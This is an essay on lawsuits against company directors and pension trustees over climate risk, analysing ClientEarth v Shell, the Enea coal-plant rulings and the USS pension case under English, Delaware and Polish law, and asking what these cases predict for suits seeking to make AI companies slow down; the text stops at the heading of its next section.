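# Climate-risk lawsuits against directors and trustees, and what they predict for suits to make AI companies slow down

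## What these lawsuits ask of a court, and the rules they must satisfy

Since 2018, shareholders, pension scheme members and campaign groups in several countries have sued company directors and pension trustees over climate change. Most of the claims share a form. The business or investment is lawful. The people in charge know its risks and have often published them. The claimant says that the law nonetheless obliges those people to hold back, for example by selling oil shares or shrinking an oil business. A suit of this kind is a *claim for restraint*: a claim that fiduciaries must shrink, slow or stop a lawful activity because of its risks. (A fiduciary is a person, such as a director or trustee, who must use their powers for someone else's benefit or for a set purpose.)

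A claim that an AI company's board must slow development could take the same form. Legal writers have begun to connect directors' duties with AI. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, argues that a board could face a claim over a sustained failure to oversee AI-related harms. But judges have dealt most directly with demands for restraint in the climate cases, so those cases are the natural basis for a forecast.

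Claims for restraint differ from the typical suit against directors, which concerns money the company has already lost and often includes an allegation that the directors took it for themselves. In a claim for restraint, the directors need not have taken anything, most of the harm is in the future, and the claimant usually wants a change in conduct more than compensation. Courts developed most of the rules below with the typical suit in mind.

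### Who owes a duty to whom

The directors of an English company owe their duties to the company itself, not to individual shareholders or other stakeholders, as Southgate explains in *Company law and corporate governance*. The company is therefore the party that can sue if they breach those duties. In Delaware, the American state where many large companies incorporate, judges say that directors owe duties to both the corporation and its stockholders.

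Pension trustees hold a fund for the scheme's members and owe duties to them, so a member has a more direct grievance than a shareholder does, though it concerns the pension and not the climate. Large schemes often use a company as the trustee. The directors of that company owe their duties to the company, so members can face the same obstacles as shareholders. Charity trustees must advance the charity's purposes. A charity has no owners, so in England the Attorney General and the regulator, the Charity Commission, protect those purposes on the public's behalf.

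None of these fiduciaries owes a general duty to the public, yet claimants are nearly always motivated by a danger to the public. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) considered an attempt to derive a duty to protect the wider economy from the duties directors owe to stockholders. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, pointed out that most of Meta's publicly traded shares belong to institutions that also invest across the rest of the market. Such investors prosper when the whole economy does. McRitchie argued that directors must therefore run the company in the way that is best for the economy as a whole.

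Laster, a judge on the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, dismissed the claim. Directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company. A company that wants its directors to serve diversified investors can write that into its charter, Laster added, but a court will not assume it. When a factory chooses a cheap and dirty process, it keeps all the extra profit while its neighbours bear most of the pollution. Economists call the neighbours' loss an externality, and the usual answers are regulation and taxes. The ruling concerns what directors must do, not whether they may choose to spare outsiders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) defends their freedom to do so.

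English law is similar. Under section 172 of the Companies Act 2006, directors must have regard to the company's impact on the community and the environment, but as part of deciding what will promote the company's success for the benefit of its members. The official notes on *Section 172* (2006) call this "enlightened shareholder value".

A claimant therefore has to argue that a danger to the world will also hurt the company, through lawsuits, new regulation, lost customers or assets that nobody wants to buy. Climate campaigners have done this fairly well, since oil companies themselves list such risks. The argument gets weaker as more of the harm falls on people outside the company, however large the danger is.

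### The company decides whether to sue

Even if the translation succeeds and the directors have wronged the company, the shareholder is still not the company. In *Foss v Harbottle*, in 1843, shareholders of the Victoria Park Company accused its directors of using the company's money to buy land from themselves for more than it was worth. The judge, Wigram, turned the shareholders away because any wrong had been done to the company, and the company had to decide whether to sue. Lawyers still call this the rule in *Foss v Harbottle*, and many quote it as the Court of Appeal put it in 1950 in *Edwards and another v Halliwell and others*: the "proper plaintiff" for a wrong to a company is the company.

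In *Sevilleja v Marex* (2020), the UK Supreme Court reaffirmed that a shareholder cannot get round the rule by suing personally for the fall in the value of the shares. The reasoning, reproduced in dcc.law's *Case Commentary*, is that shareholders have entrusted the company's right to sue to its decision-making organs, which include the majority of members voting in general meeting.

The rule leaves a gap, because directors will seldom make the company sue them. Judges filled it with an exception, the *derivative claim*, which is a lawsuit that a shareholder or other permitted person brings in the company's name, usually against its own directors. If the claim succeeds, the company gets the benefit, not the shareholder. David Kershaw, a company law scholar, explains in *The rule in Foss v Harbottle is dead* that English judges allowed such a claim only where the wrongdoers also controlled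 the shareholders' meeting. *Companies Act 2006, Part 11* (2006) replaced most of this case law with a statutory procedure. Most lawyers think the Act dropped the requirement of wrongdoer control, though no provision states this.

The procedure covers proposed acts as well as past ones, so a shareholder who wants to restrain a company can in principle challenge a plan before it does any damage.

### The English duties and the permission test

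Climate claimants have relied mainly on sections 172 and 174 of the Act. *ClientEarth v Shell Plc* (Trower, 2023), the High Court judgment on Shell's climate strategy, gives a full account of both.

Section 172 requires a director to act in the way that he or she considers, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success. The claimant has to prove a lack of good faith. A director who acts on an honest belief does not breach this duty, even if the belief is unreasonable and mistaken. Irrational conduct may be evidence that a director was not acting honestly, but Trower rejected the argument that irrationality is a breach on its own.

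Section 174 looks more promising. It requires directors to act with the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person, measured both by what can be expected of someone in that job and by what the particular director knows and can do. But judges find a breach only if the board's decision fell outside the range of reasonable decisions open to it at the time, meaning that no reasonable board could have made it. Proving that a more cautious plan would have been better is therefore not enough to establish a breach.

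Before trial, the shareholder must apply under section 261 of the Companies Act 2006 for permission to continue the claim. The application has two stages.

At the first stage, the judge normally decides on the papers and considers only the claimant's evidence, although the company may submit written arguments. The judge must dismiss the application unless it shows a *prima facie case* for permission, meaning a case that would succeed if the defendant gave no answer. That is a higher bar than a seriously arguable case. The judge takes the evidence at its "reasonable highest" but need not assume that every alleged fact is true. A claimant who loses on the papers has seven days to ask for a hearing.

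At the second stage the company and the directors take part, and the judge applies section 263 of the Companies Act 2006. The judge must refuse permission if a person trying to promote the company's success would not continue the claim, or if the company has authorised or ratified the conduct. Otherwise the judge weighs factors that include the claimant's good faith, the importance that a person trying to promote the company's success would attach to the claim, the likelihood of ratification, and whether the company has decided not to sue. The judge must also pay particular regard to the views of members who have no personal interest in the matter. Trower held that these criteria also influence the decision at the first stage.

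Two of these rules make claims for restraint difficult. If most shareholders have voted for the strategy being challenged, their votes weigh against the court giving permission. The claim must also be brought in good faith, and even a sincere claimant fails that test if their main purpose is to advance a policy agenda and they would not have sued without it. Campaigners are the people most willing to pay for this kind of litigation, so the test tends to exclude the most likely claimants.

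### The Delaware rules

Directors of Delaware corporations owe duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to pay attention and inform themselves. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put the corporation's interests ahead of their own.

The *business judgment rule* protects most decisions directors make. Judges presume that disinterested directors who decide on an informed basis and in good faith acted properly, and will not second-guess their decisions. The Delaware Court of Chancery explained the reasoning at length in a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages. Judges examine how the board reached its decision, and the claimant must show at least gross negligence in that process. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, William Allen, then head of the same court, wrote that even a decision a judge thinks "stupid" or "egregious" creates no liability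 if the board used a rational process or tried in good faith to advance the company's interests. On paper, this protects directors more than the English test, which lets a judge review the substance of a decision in extreme cases.

Companies can also protect directors through exculpation. Under section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a charter may free directors from paying damages for breach of the duty of care, but not for disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law or improper personal gain. Since August 2022 a charter may protect senior officers too, though not in derivative suits. The duty of care still applies after exculpation, and a court can still issue an injunction, according to National Law Review's *Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Section 102(b)(7)*.

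A charter that protects directors from damages for carelessness can also block a claim for restraint, even when the claimant wants an order rather than damages, because of how Delaware handles the problem in *Foss v Harbottle*. A stockholder must either ask the board to sue and show that it wrongly refused, or plead specific facts showing that asking would have been futile. One common way to show futility is to argue that most of the directors face a substantial likelihood of personal liability. Directors protected by the charter face no such likelihood on a carelessness claim. So a claimant who alleges nothing worse than carelessness will usually fail at this preliminary step, whatever order they seek, unless most of the board lacks independence for some other reason.

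This pushes claimants towards the *duty of oversight*, or Caremark duty. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up board-level monitoring of the company's central risks and to respond to the warnings that reach them. They are liable only if they knew they were failing to do so, so a breach counts as disloyalty, which exculpation cannot cover.

### Why judges defer to boards, and what the deference costs

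English and American judges give similar reasons for not second-guessing directors' decisions, the first being that judges lack business expertise. Lewison, an English judge whom Trower quotes, called weighing the section 172 factors "essentially a commercial decision" and thought judges poorly placed to make it unless the case is clear. Allen likewise worried about "ill-equipped judges or juries".

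In the Citigroup case, the Delaware Court of Chancery stressed the problem of hindsight. People who know how a gamble ended tend to overestimate how foreseeable the ending was. A board may have correctly judged that a huge loss was unlikely and then been unlucky, and a judge looking back can hardly tell bad luck from bad judgment. Directors who expected to be held liable for bad luck would stop taking risks that investors want them to take.

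Judges also point out that shareholders elect the directors and can replace them, and that a shareholder who dislikes the strategy can put it to a vote.

Some of these reasons fit a claim for restraint better than others. Hindsight is a poor reason for deference when the harm has not happened yet, because the judge has no outcome to be biased by, although forecasting the harm may be no easier. Shareholder choice is a persuasive reason when shareholders bear the losses, but less so when most of the losses would fall on people without a vote. Expertise is the strongest reason, because deciding how fast an oil company should shrink means weighing prices, technology, jobs and rivals together, which is hard to do well in a trial.

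The main objection is that deference can leave a duty without a remedy. Gentile and Christensen (2009), two Delaware practitioners, wrote that the Citigroup decision acknowledged for the first time that directors have a duty to oversee business risk, and then made it extraordinarily difficult to win a case on it. Laster's opinion in the Meta case explains how this can happen. The *standard of conduct* is what directors ought to do, but judges assess them afterwards by a *standard of review* that is often much more lenient. Defenders of the gap can reply that conscience, elections and regulators still influence directors where judges do not. That is a fair answer for losses a company can recover from, but a weaker one for an irreversible disaster, since elections and new rules often come after the damage.

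### Five points at which a claim can fail

Laster borrows four questions that US Supreme Court Justice Felix Frankfurter asked in 1943 about anyone described as a fiduciary: to whom do they owe duties, what are those duties, how have they failed in them, and what follows from the failure? A claim for restraint can fail at five points: any of these four questions, or the practical one of who may sue and with what proof.

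Outsiders lack *standing*, the legal right to bring a particular claim, and shareholders often do too. The *duty* the claimant relies on may be one that the directors owe to nobody, or at least not to the company. Whether there was a *breach* depends on the range of reasonable decisions and the business judgment rule. The claimant also needs *evidence*. It is a grave allegation that every member of a board went beyond what any reasonable director could decide, and Trower thought it proper to expect admissible expert evidence in support even at the first stage. A claim can also fail on *remedy* alone. English judges will not order a company to do something if they would have to supervise it constantly, or if the order is too vague for anyone to tell whether the company has obeyed, as "manage this risk properly" would be. A precise order, such as a fixed cut by a fixed date, avoids the vagueness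 but would require the judge to choose the company's strategy, which the doctrine of deference forbids.

The law of the place where a company is incorporated governs its directors' duties. Trower applied English law to Shell's directors for that reason, and the Delaware court applied Delaware law to Citigroup's. An English ruling is therefore at most persuasive in Delaware. A judge there would not apply section 263 or the English range test, and could ignore the result in any English climate case. The reasoning in those cases is more relevant, especially the doubts about judges' competence to run a business and about orders they cannot supervise. Delaware judges already share the first doubt, and would have to face the second as soon as a claimant asked them to slow a company down.

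## ClientEarth v Shell: the claim that directors mismanaged climate risk

In 2023 ClientEarth, an environmental law charity that owned 27 shares in Shell, asked the High Court in London for permission to sue all eleven of the oil company's directors on the company's behalf. According to ClientEarth's *Court fails to engage with key climate risk arguments in Shell directors* (2023), this was the first derivative claim anywhere that tried to hold directors personally liable for mismanaging climate risk. It was also clearly a claim for restraint, because selling oil and gas is lawful, Shell had published the risks, and ClientEarth argued that the only proper way to reduce them was to shrink the fossil fuel business.

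The claim never got past the first stage of the permission test. Trower refused permission without a hearing on 12 May 2023. ClientEarth used its right to a hearing, held on 12 July, and on 24 July Trower refused again in a longer judgment and dismissed the claim. On 14 November 2023 Newey, a Court of Appeal judge, refused permission to appeal in *ClientEarth v Shell Plc & Ors*. He too decided without a hearing, and under the court's rules his decision was final.

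Two other senior judges have since discussed the case outside court. In *ClientEarth v Shell*, Carnwath (2024) found Trower's reasons for stopping it so early unpersuasive. Carnwath is a retired Supreme Court judge who headed the Law Commission, the official law reform body, when it completed the work behind the Companies Act. In *Directors' duties and climate change*, Sales (2025) reserved his opinion on that criticism, perhaps because he is a serving Supreme Court judge, but he discussed at length what a stronger claim would need.

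### What ClientEarth alleged

In April 2021 Shell's board published an energy transition strategy that aimed to make the company a net zero business by 2050. The board described its targets as consistent with the Paris Agreement's aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C. ClientEarth supported the net zero goal but argued that the board's plans would not achieve it.

Much of the dispute concerned how to count emissions. Scope 1 emissions come directly from Shell's own operations, such as producing oil and gas. Scope 2 emissions come from generating the energy those operations use. Scope 3 emissions come from customers burning what Shell sells, and they make up more than 90% of the total. By 2030, the board planned to halve Scope 1 and 2 emissions, but for the products Shell sells it promised only a 20% cut in carbon intensity, meaning emissions per unit of energy. A company can meet an intensity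 target while its total emissions rise if it sells enough extra energy. According to ClientEarth's *Claimant's Skeleton Argument for Permission to Appeal*, Shell's former chief executive told the 2021 annual meeting that he could not say what total emissions would be in 2030, even if Shell met its intensity targets.

ClientEarth argued that when a company like Shell deals with climate risk, the general duties in sections 172 and 174 of the Companies Act give rise to six "incidental" ones. The directors would have to:

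- base their judgments about climate risk on a reasonable consensus of scientific opinion;
- give climate risk appropriate weight;
- take reasonable measures to protect Shell's long-term profitability and resilience as the world economy moves into line with the 1.5°C goal;
- adopt strategies that are reasonably likely to meet Shell's own climate targets;
- keep those strategies reasonably within the control of present and future directors;
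- take reasonable steps to make sure that Shell meets its legal obligations.

ClientEarth alleged three kinds of breach. First, the board had set no targets for total Scope 3 emissions before 2050. Second, ClientEarth objected to how the board planned to reach net zero. Shell had 27 significant oil and gas projects under construction, with 2.48 billion barrels of oil, and ClientEarth said that investment on this scale made no sense for a company preparing for a low-carbon economy. Renewables and related businesses were getting only 12% to 14% of capital spending. ClientEarth also thought the board relied too heavily on carbon capture and carbon credits, neither of which would protect Shell if its fossil fuel business lost its value. Third, a Dutch court had ordered Shell in 2021 to cut its emissions by a net 45% by 2030, and ClientEarth said the board had no plan to comply in time.

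ClientEarth asked for a declaration that the directors had breached their duties. It also asked for a mandatory injunction, a court order that would have required them to adopt and implement a climate strategy consistent with those duties and to comply with the Dutch order immediately. It did not ask for damages, despite the talk of personal liability.

### An accepted risk and a disputed response

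Trower held that ClientEarth had made out a prima facie case that Shell faced material and foreseeable risks from climate change. Shell broadly agreed, though it disputed how ClientEarth had described some of the risks. Shell would have struggled to deny them, because its directors had already identified lower demand and thinner margins for oil and gas as its main climate-related financial risk.

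Doubt about climate science therefore played no part in the result. The uncertainty that mattered was about how fast Shell should shrink, what it should build instead and how much profit it should give up. Proof that a danger is real does not settle those questions, and Trower moved straight on to what he called the "more important question" of how Shell had responded and whether that response was a breach of duty.

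Directors' ordinary duty of care covers climate risk along with every other material risk to a business, but Trower refused to recognise any duty specific to climate. After its defeat, ClientEarth said the High Court had confirmed that directors have a duty to manage climate risk, which is right only with respect to the ordinary duty.

### The six duties and the honesty test

Trower rejected the six incidental duties because they would dictate how directors run the business. Parliament gave directors a list of considerations and left them to decide how much weight to give each one. A duty to give climate risk "appropriate weight" would require a judge to decide that instead.

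At the hearing ClientEarth argued that these duties followed logically from what Shell's board had already decided, and dropped its claim that every board in Shell's position owes them. Because the directors had concluded that net zero by 2050 was good for Shell, it said, a judge could hold them to that conclusion without choosing a strategy for them. Shell replied that if judges should not choose the strategy, they should not choose how to carry it out either. Trower agreed, and held that adopting a climate strategy did not give climate risk an "overriding status" and that directors must keep an open mind and go on weighing everything else.

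On appeal, Newey agreed that the six duties do not exist as such. He said the proper question is whether the directors *unreasonably* failed to give climate risk appropriate weight, and so failed to take reasonable care. A future claimant can therefore still cite every item on ClientEarth's list as a reason for calling a decision careless.

The claim under section 172 failed more completely. That duty depends on whether directors acted in good faith, but ClientEarth's lawyers had told Trower that proving irrationality was enough to show a breach. He thought they were confusing irrationality with a lack of good faith. Newey added that the written claim did not appear to allege that the directors had acted against what they believed were Shell's interests.

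ClientEarth objected that shareholders would then have no remedy even if an entire board behaved irrationally. The gap is smaller than that, because a decision that no reasonable board could make would still breach the duty of care in section 174. According to Sales, judges also drop the honesty test if directors never considered whether a decision was in the company's interests, or unreasonably overlooked a very material interest. They then ask what an honest and intelligent person in the directors' position could reasonably have believed.

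ClientEarth could not use that qualification, because its best argument was that the board had studied climate change, set targets and then failed to plan for them. Trower pointed out that a board with policies and targets for net zero has plainly considered the matter. The strategy ClientEarth cited as evidence of carelessness therefore helped prove that the directors had met their duty under section 172.

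The complaint about the Dutch order failed because Trower found that directors have no separate duty in English law to ensure their company obeys a foreign court.

### Could a reasonable board have chosen Shell's plan?

That left the duty of care. ClientEarth accepted that it had to show the board's approach fell outside the range of reasonable decisions. Trower found three main weaknesses in this part of its case.

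The first was the lack of expert evidence. Most of ClientEarth's material came in a long witness statement from Paul Benson, one of its senior lawyers, who gathered research from international agencies, think tanks and Shell's own publications. Benson said he had no expertise in climate science, economics, oil and gas price forecasting or accounting, and Trower gave his opinions very little weight. The research Benson had collected was still opinion, and citing it in a lawyer's statement did not make it fact. Trower thought such a serious charge needed expert evidence.

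ClientEarth replied that it had always meant to call experts later, once it had the court's permission and knew which facts Shell disputed. Shell had not challenged the accuracy of Benson's account. ClientEarth also cited earlier rulings in which judges had let claims against directors proceed without experts, including a 2018 ruling by Trower himself. Newey was not persuaded, but he said Trower had found only that this claim needed an expert, given what it alleged, and not that every derivative claim does.

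Carnwath found the treatment of Benson's evidence "most surprising". When a campaign group challenges a local authority's decision, its lawyer routinely assembles the facts in a witness statement, and nobody asks for an expert. He thought this case was similar, because it concerned how the directors had made their decisions and needed no technical judgment.

Whether he is right depends on the legal test, which was whether any reasonable oil company board could have adopted Shell's plan. To apply it, a judge needs to know what such companies can afford, what their rivals are doing and how quickly demand may change. A lawyer's summary of published research is poor evidence on those matters, though it might have been enough to justify a fuller hearing. A careful lawyer with Shell's annual reports could probably have answered a different question, whether Shell had any plan for reaching its own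 target.

The second weakness was that there is no universally accepted method for reaching the targets Shell had set. Benson himself accepted that there was not even a single accepted way to assess whether a company's plans match the Paris goal. Without expert evidence, Trower found it very difficult to say that no reasonable board could have chosen Shell's approach.

Carnwath objected that this does not begin to answer the charge that Shell had no *credible* method at all. Logically, his is the stronger argument. Doctors may disagree about the best treatment for a disease and still agree that some treatments are useless. ClientEarth had evidence that Shell's method was not credible. It cited an estimate that Shell's total emissions would have to fall by 36% between 2019 and 2030 to match the International Energy Agency's net zero scenario, but were on course to rise by 3%. In a later press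 release it gave a forecast of a 5% fall in net emissions, which is a different measure but still far short of what the scenario requires. Yet the lack of an agreed method helps directors in practice. Sales thought that widespread disagreement about how companies should respond to climate change will tend to widen the range of decisions open to directors.

Trower treated the third weakness, which concerned balancing, as fundamental. The directors of a company as large and complex as Shell have to weigh climate risk against many other commercial considerations. ClientEarth had concentrated on climate risk. It had barely acknowledged the need for this balancing and had not explained how the directors got it wrong.

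Carnwath could not see how this was relevant, because he thought the directors had already weighed the strategy against Shell's other aims when they adopted it. The only remaining issue, in his view, was whether they had credible policies for achieving it. ClientEarth made the same point and added that Shell had never said it had abandoned the strategy or ranked it below other aims.

Trower's view seems stronger on this point. A promise to reach net zero by 2050 gives directors little guidance on how much profit to give up in the 2020s, or what to do if gas prices double. Boards may also change their minds. ClientEarth says that after it filed the claim, Shell's board dropped its targets for reducing oil production and slashed investment in renewables. If judges held directors to ambitious voluntary targets, cautious boards would have a good reason to set weak ones or none. The objection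 is persuasive where directors keep telling investors that they are on course for a goal they know they will miss. But the natural complaint there is that the directors are misleading investors, and ClientEarth had not built its case on that.

### Orders nobody could police

Trower held that the orders ClientEarth wanted were a reason to stop the case. The injunction would have required the directors to manage climate risk in compliance with their statutory duties. They already had to do that, and the parties disagreed about what compliance meant. The parties could have ended up back in court over every disputed investment, and Trower thought the disruption might do Shell the same harm that ClientEarth said it was trying to prevent.

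ClientEarth's lawyers answered that the judge could draft a suitable order after the trial, once it was clear which duties the directors had breached. Trower rejected this because when the whole purpose of a claim is to make a company run its business differently, the claimant has to say precisely how at the outset. Saying so also shows how far the claim would intrude on the board's decisions.

ClientEarth then suggested to the Court of Appeal that a judge could, for example, order the directors to set targets for total emissions. That order would be clearer, but it would not specify the size of the cut. A board could comply by promising a 1% cut, and ClientEarth could hardly ask the judge to require a larger one, because it had said from the start that it was not asking for any particular strategy. Even Carnwath, who disagreed with much of the judgment, accepted that an injunction would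 be hard to draft and impracticable to enforce.

The declaration, by contrast, would have stated that the directors were in breach and left them to decide what to do about it, so nobody would have had to supervise anything. Trower nevertheless saw no legitimate purpose in it. He reasoned that judges' role is not to express views about directors' conduct that have no practical effect, and that shareholders who want to express such views can vote at a general meeting. Carnwath answered that a declaration would have had "a very powerful effect", since a board that a court has found in breach would feel bound to put things right. Government bodies routinely respond to declarations that way. Newey said only that Trower's comments on remedies made good sense, which hardly answers Carnwath's point, probably the strongest of his criticisms. Still, the point would not have saved the claim, because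 the court would first have had to find a breach.

### ClientEarth's motive and the other shareholders

Trower accepted that ClientEarth honestly believed its claim would benefit Shell in the long run, but suspected that its main purpose was to advance its own policy agenda. He drew that inference because ClientEarth owned 27 shares but was proposing to run a huge and exceptionally expensive case, and he held that it had not produced enough evidence to counter the inference. Newey found it hard to imagine that the charity owned the shares as an investment.

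Carnwath conceded that ClientEarth would probably not have started the case without its policy agenda. He thought this should not matter, because the case's direct purpose was to benefit the company by carrying out a strategy its own directors had chosen. ClientEarth warned that Trower's approach could exclude any shareholder with a social agenda that stands to gain less than the lawsuit would cost, such as the Church of England.

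The warning is serious because almost no shareholder owns enough of a company the size of Shell to recover the cost of such a case through a higher share price. Sales added that financial and policy motives may become harder to tell apart as more investors and customers care about both.

The other shareholders' votes also counted against ClientEarth. At Shell's 2021 annual meeting, 88.4% of the votes cast supported the transition strategy. In 2022, 80% supported a progress report on it, and the figure in 2023 was similar. Investors holding 12.2 million shares, about 0.17% of the company, supported the lawsuit, and holders of another 12.5 million wrote that they agreed with its arguments. ClientEarth stressed that its backers managed £450 billion, but that figure covers all the assets they managed, not just their Shell shares.

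A larger minority wanted Shell to do more about the climate. Resolutions from the activist shareholder group Follow This won 30.47% of the vote in 2021 and 20.29% in 2022. Trower read those votes as support for more information about the strategy, not for suing the board. That seems fair, since a shareholder may want a company to change its strategy without wanting it to sue all its directors.

All this was relevant to whether an independent director trying to promote Shell's success would launch this lawsuit against the whole board, a test Trower found useful. He was sure that no such director would, and Newey considered this enough on its own to dismiss the claim.

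### The costs order

The losing side in an English case usually pays the winner's legal costs. But at the first stage of a derivative claim, the company need not take part, and if it does so without the court's invitation, it normally pays its own costs. Shell had volunteered written arguments in March 2023 and sent a team of barristers to the July hearing.

The judge still ordered ClientEarth to pay Shell's costs. In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc & Ors*, Trower (2023) called the case "far from the norm" because the publicity meant that even a preliminary ruling against Shell could have hurt the company. The claim also attacked the whole board's plans for the future without identifying a measurable loss, and a full permission hearing would have been unusually expensive. ClientEarth's own lawyers had worked for free, but the Law Gazette reported that Shell's costs were likely to run well into seven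 figures.

ClientEarth said that neither side could find a previous order of this kind. It also said that Shell was contradicting itself, because the judge would not have needed Shell's help to dismiss a claim as weak as Shell said this one was. Trower's ruling partly supports this argument. He said that Shell's submissions had helped him to find the right path. Without them, he said, he could not rule out ordering a full hearing, so the claim might have survived the first stage.

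Carnwath called the order an unfortunate precedent, chiefly because later claimants will not know what they are risking. Most of Trower's reasons would apply to any claim for restraint against a famous company, because these claims attract publicity, concern the future and challenge the board as a whole. A campaign group has to assume it may receive a very large bill even if it loses at the first stage.

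### What better evidence could have changed

Sales considered the lack of evidence fatal to the claim. It somewhat surprised him, because plenty of experts could have testified, and he wondered whether ClientEarth had found them too expensive. He thought a similar claim with better evidence might get past the permission stage.

ClientEarth needed a witness who understood how large energy companies work and could explain why the board's plan made no sense even after allowing for everything else the directors had to consider. A climate scientist would not have been enough, because Shell already accepted the risk. The right witness could have answered Trower's first and third objections, and might also have dealt with the second by showing that every respectable method led to the same conclusion about Shell's plan.

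Winning at trial would be much harder. Shell would call its own experts, and Sales doubted that a judge could easily decide between the two sides' experts. Such disagreement favours the directors, because a judge will find it hard to say that no reasonable board could have chosen a strategy that competent people defend. The claimant needs near agreement among experts that the board's plan is indefensible, and large companies rarely adopt such plans openly.

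A different claimant or request could address some of the other problems. A pension fund with a large stake would remove most of the doubts about motive, and a claimant could ask only for a declaration and try to persuade a higher court that Carnwath is right about its value. But the section 172 claim would still fail, because expert evidence cannot show that honest directors acted dishonestly. It also cannot undo an 80% vote for the board's strategy.

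Sales thought the most effective challenges would attack how directors reached a decision rather than its merits. For example, a board might never have considered the threat that extreme weather poses to particular assets. A judge can criticise that failure without claiming to know more about business than the directors do.

He also pointed to two 2024 rulings against governments. The High Court in London found that a British minister had acted irrationally in adopting plans to meet the country's carbon budget, because of an unexplained gap in the evidence for them. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland, which had adopted the Paris target without a credible strategy for meeting it. Sales suggested that such reasoning might serve as a model for company law. It resembles the argument that ClientEarth made and Trower rejected. But the minister was working to a carbon budget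 required by statute, whereas Shell had chosen its target and could change it. Sales's other suggestion may therefore matter more, which is that the range of reasonable decisions could narrow if Parliament sets clearer standards for directors or the effects of climate change become extreme.

### ClientEarth v Enea: a win on other grounds

ClientEarth had already won a company law case in Poland over a fossil fuel project. Two Polish energy companies, Enea and Energa, planned to build Ostrołęka C, a €1.2 billion coal-fired power station with a capacity of one gigawatt. At an extraordinary meeting on 24 September 2018, Enea's shareholders passed a resolution consenting to the start of construction. ClientEarth, which owned shares in Enea, sued the following month to have the resolution struck down.

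A court in Poznań ruled in ClientEarth's favour on 31 July 2019. Enea's notice to the stock exchange, *District Court's ruling on declaring a resolution of the Company's Extraordinary General* (2019), confirms that the court declared the resolution null and void. ClientEarth presented the ruling as a climate-risk victory in its press release, *Court win in world-first climate risk case puts future of Ostrołęka C* (2019).

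According to the more exact notes at the end of the same release, ClientEarth had argued, among other things, that the resolution was an impermissible instruction to Enea's management board and that it would harm the company's economic interests because coal faced rising carbon prices and cheaper competition from renewables. The court upheld the first argument, so it did not need to decide the second. The Climate Litigation Database's *ClientEarth v. Enea* gives the legal reasoning. Under the Polish Commercial Companies Code, the management board runs a company's affairs, so the shareholders' meeting exceeded its powers by giving the board what amounted to a binding instruction. An appeal court upheld the ruling on 8 July 2020.

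The court therefore protected managers' freedom to run the company without ruling on climate risk or on whether a careful director could have approved the plant. A similar principle defeated ClientEarth in London four years later, when it asked a judge to intrude on that freedom as shareholders had in Poland.

According to the Database, the investor abandoned the coal project because of the ruling. The ruling may have contributed, but the project was in trouble anyway. In August 2019 it still lacked more than 3 billion złoty of finance, and EU carbon prices had risen from below €6 a tonne in late 2016 to nearly €30. By the time the ruling became final, BiznesAlert's *Polish Briefing* (2020) was already describing the coal plan as one the project company had pursued "until recently".

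A later lawsuit raises another form of the question the Polish court left open. In December 2023 Enea itself sued former members of its management and supervisory boards, and their liability insurers, for more than 656 million złoty. The Climate Litigation Database's *Enea v. former board members and D&O insurers* records the allegation that the board members breached their duties by approving the plant despite financial and climate-related warnings. Poland's state audit office had criticised Enea's risk management in 2021 and recommended holding those responsible to account. Shareholders approved the lawsuit in January 2024 with 87% support.

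This claim avoids most of the obstacles that ClientEarth faced in England. The company is suing in its own name, its shareholders have voted for the case, and it is seeking compensation for a loss that has already happened. The claim also comes years after the decision it challenges, too late to stop anyone from starting the project.

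## McGaughey v USS and McVeigh v Rest: pension members challenge their trustees

ClientEarth had so little to gain from its 27 Shell shares that a judge doubted its motives for suing. Pension scheme members' motives are harder to doubt, because their retirement income depends on how trustees invest over several decades. They will lose money if climate change destroys the value of their scheme's oil shares.

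Members in two countries have tried to turn that interest into a legal claim. In England, two academics sued the directors of the company that runs one of the country's largest private pension schemes for having no adequate plan to sell its fossil fuel investments, and lost at every stage. In Australia, a member of a large fund sued over what it would tell him about climate change, then widened his claim to cover how it managed the risk. The fund settled just before the trial.

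### Members, fund, trustee company and directors

The Universities Superannuation Scheme (USS) provides pensions for university staff across the United Kingdom. Ewan McGaughey, a legal scholar at King's College London, and Neil Davies, an epidemiologist at the University of Bristol, began their case in October 2021. USS then had about 476,000 members and £87.8 billion of assets.

Those assets sit in a trust fund whose trustee is a company, Universities Superannuation Scheme Limited. According to McGaughey and Davies's *Claim Form* (2021), the company has no shareholders, and its only members are its directors, who become members automatically. A body representing the universities supplies four of the directors and the lecturers' union supplies three, but since December 2018 only the board has been able to remove a director. The company makes neither profit nor loss, because it recovers its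 costs under the scheme's rules.

The trustee company owes its duties to the scheme's members, while its directors owe theirs to the company. So if the directors make the company invest badly, members can sue the company for breach of trust, and the company can sue the directors. Wilberforce Chambers explains that members may want to bring the company's claim themselves when the company seems unwilling to.

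McGaughey and Davies chose to sue through the company, arguing that its directors would never sue themselves and that it had no other members who could step in. This also let them seek remedies that an ordinary claim against the trustee might not have delivered. They asked the court to declare that individual directors had breached their duties, replace the current board, and order the company to cover their legal costs.

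The claimants could not use the Companies Act procedure for derivative claims, which is open only to members of a company, because they were members of the pension scheme and not of the trustee company. They had to rely on the older common law instead. Leech, the judge who first heard the case, accepted that pension members might sometimes be able to bring a common law derivative claim, according to HSF Kramer's *Court dismisses claims against trustee directors of the USS* (2022). In *Holding USS Directors Accountable, and the Start of the End* (2022), McGaughey treated that as an important gain.

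The claimants had to pass a demanding test to continue their claim, which Andrew Short and Helen Pugh, the barristers who represented the trustee company, set out in New Law Journal (2022). They needed a sufficient interest, which meant showing that the company had suffered a loss and that their own loss reflected it. They also needed a prima facie case on the merits, and a prima facie case that the claim fell within an exception to the rule in *Foss v Harbottle*. Finally, the judge had to think it appropriate for the claim to continue. The exception they relied on covers "fraud", which judges read widely here to include any deliberate or dishonest breach of duty, and any breach from which the directors personally benefit.

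In 2006 Parliament made it easier for shareholders to sue directors, but the old rules still apply to everyone else. Someone with one share in an oil company therefore faces an easier test for suing its directors than a lecturer with thirty years of pension contributions faces for suing the directors of the pension scheme's trustee company.

### The argument for selling

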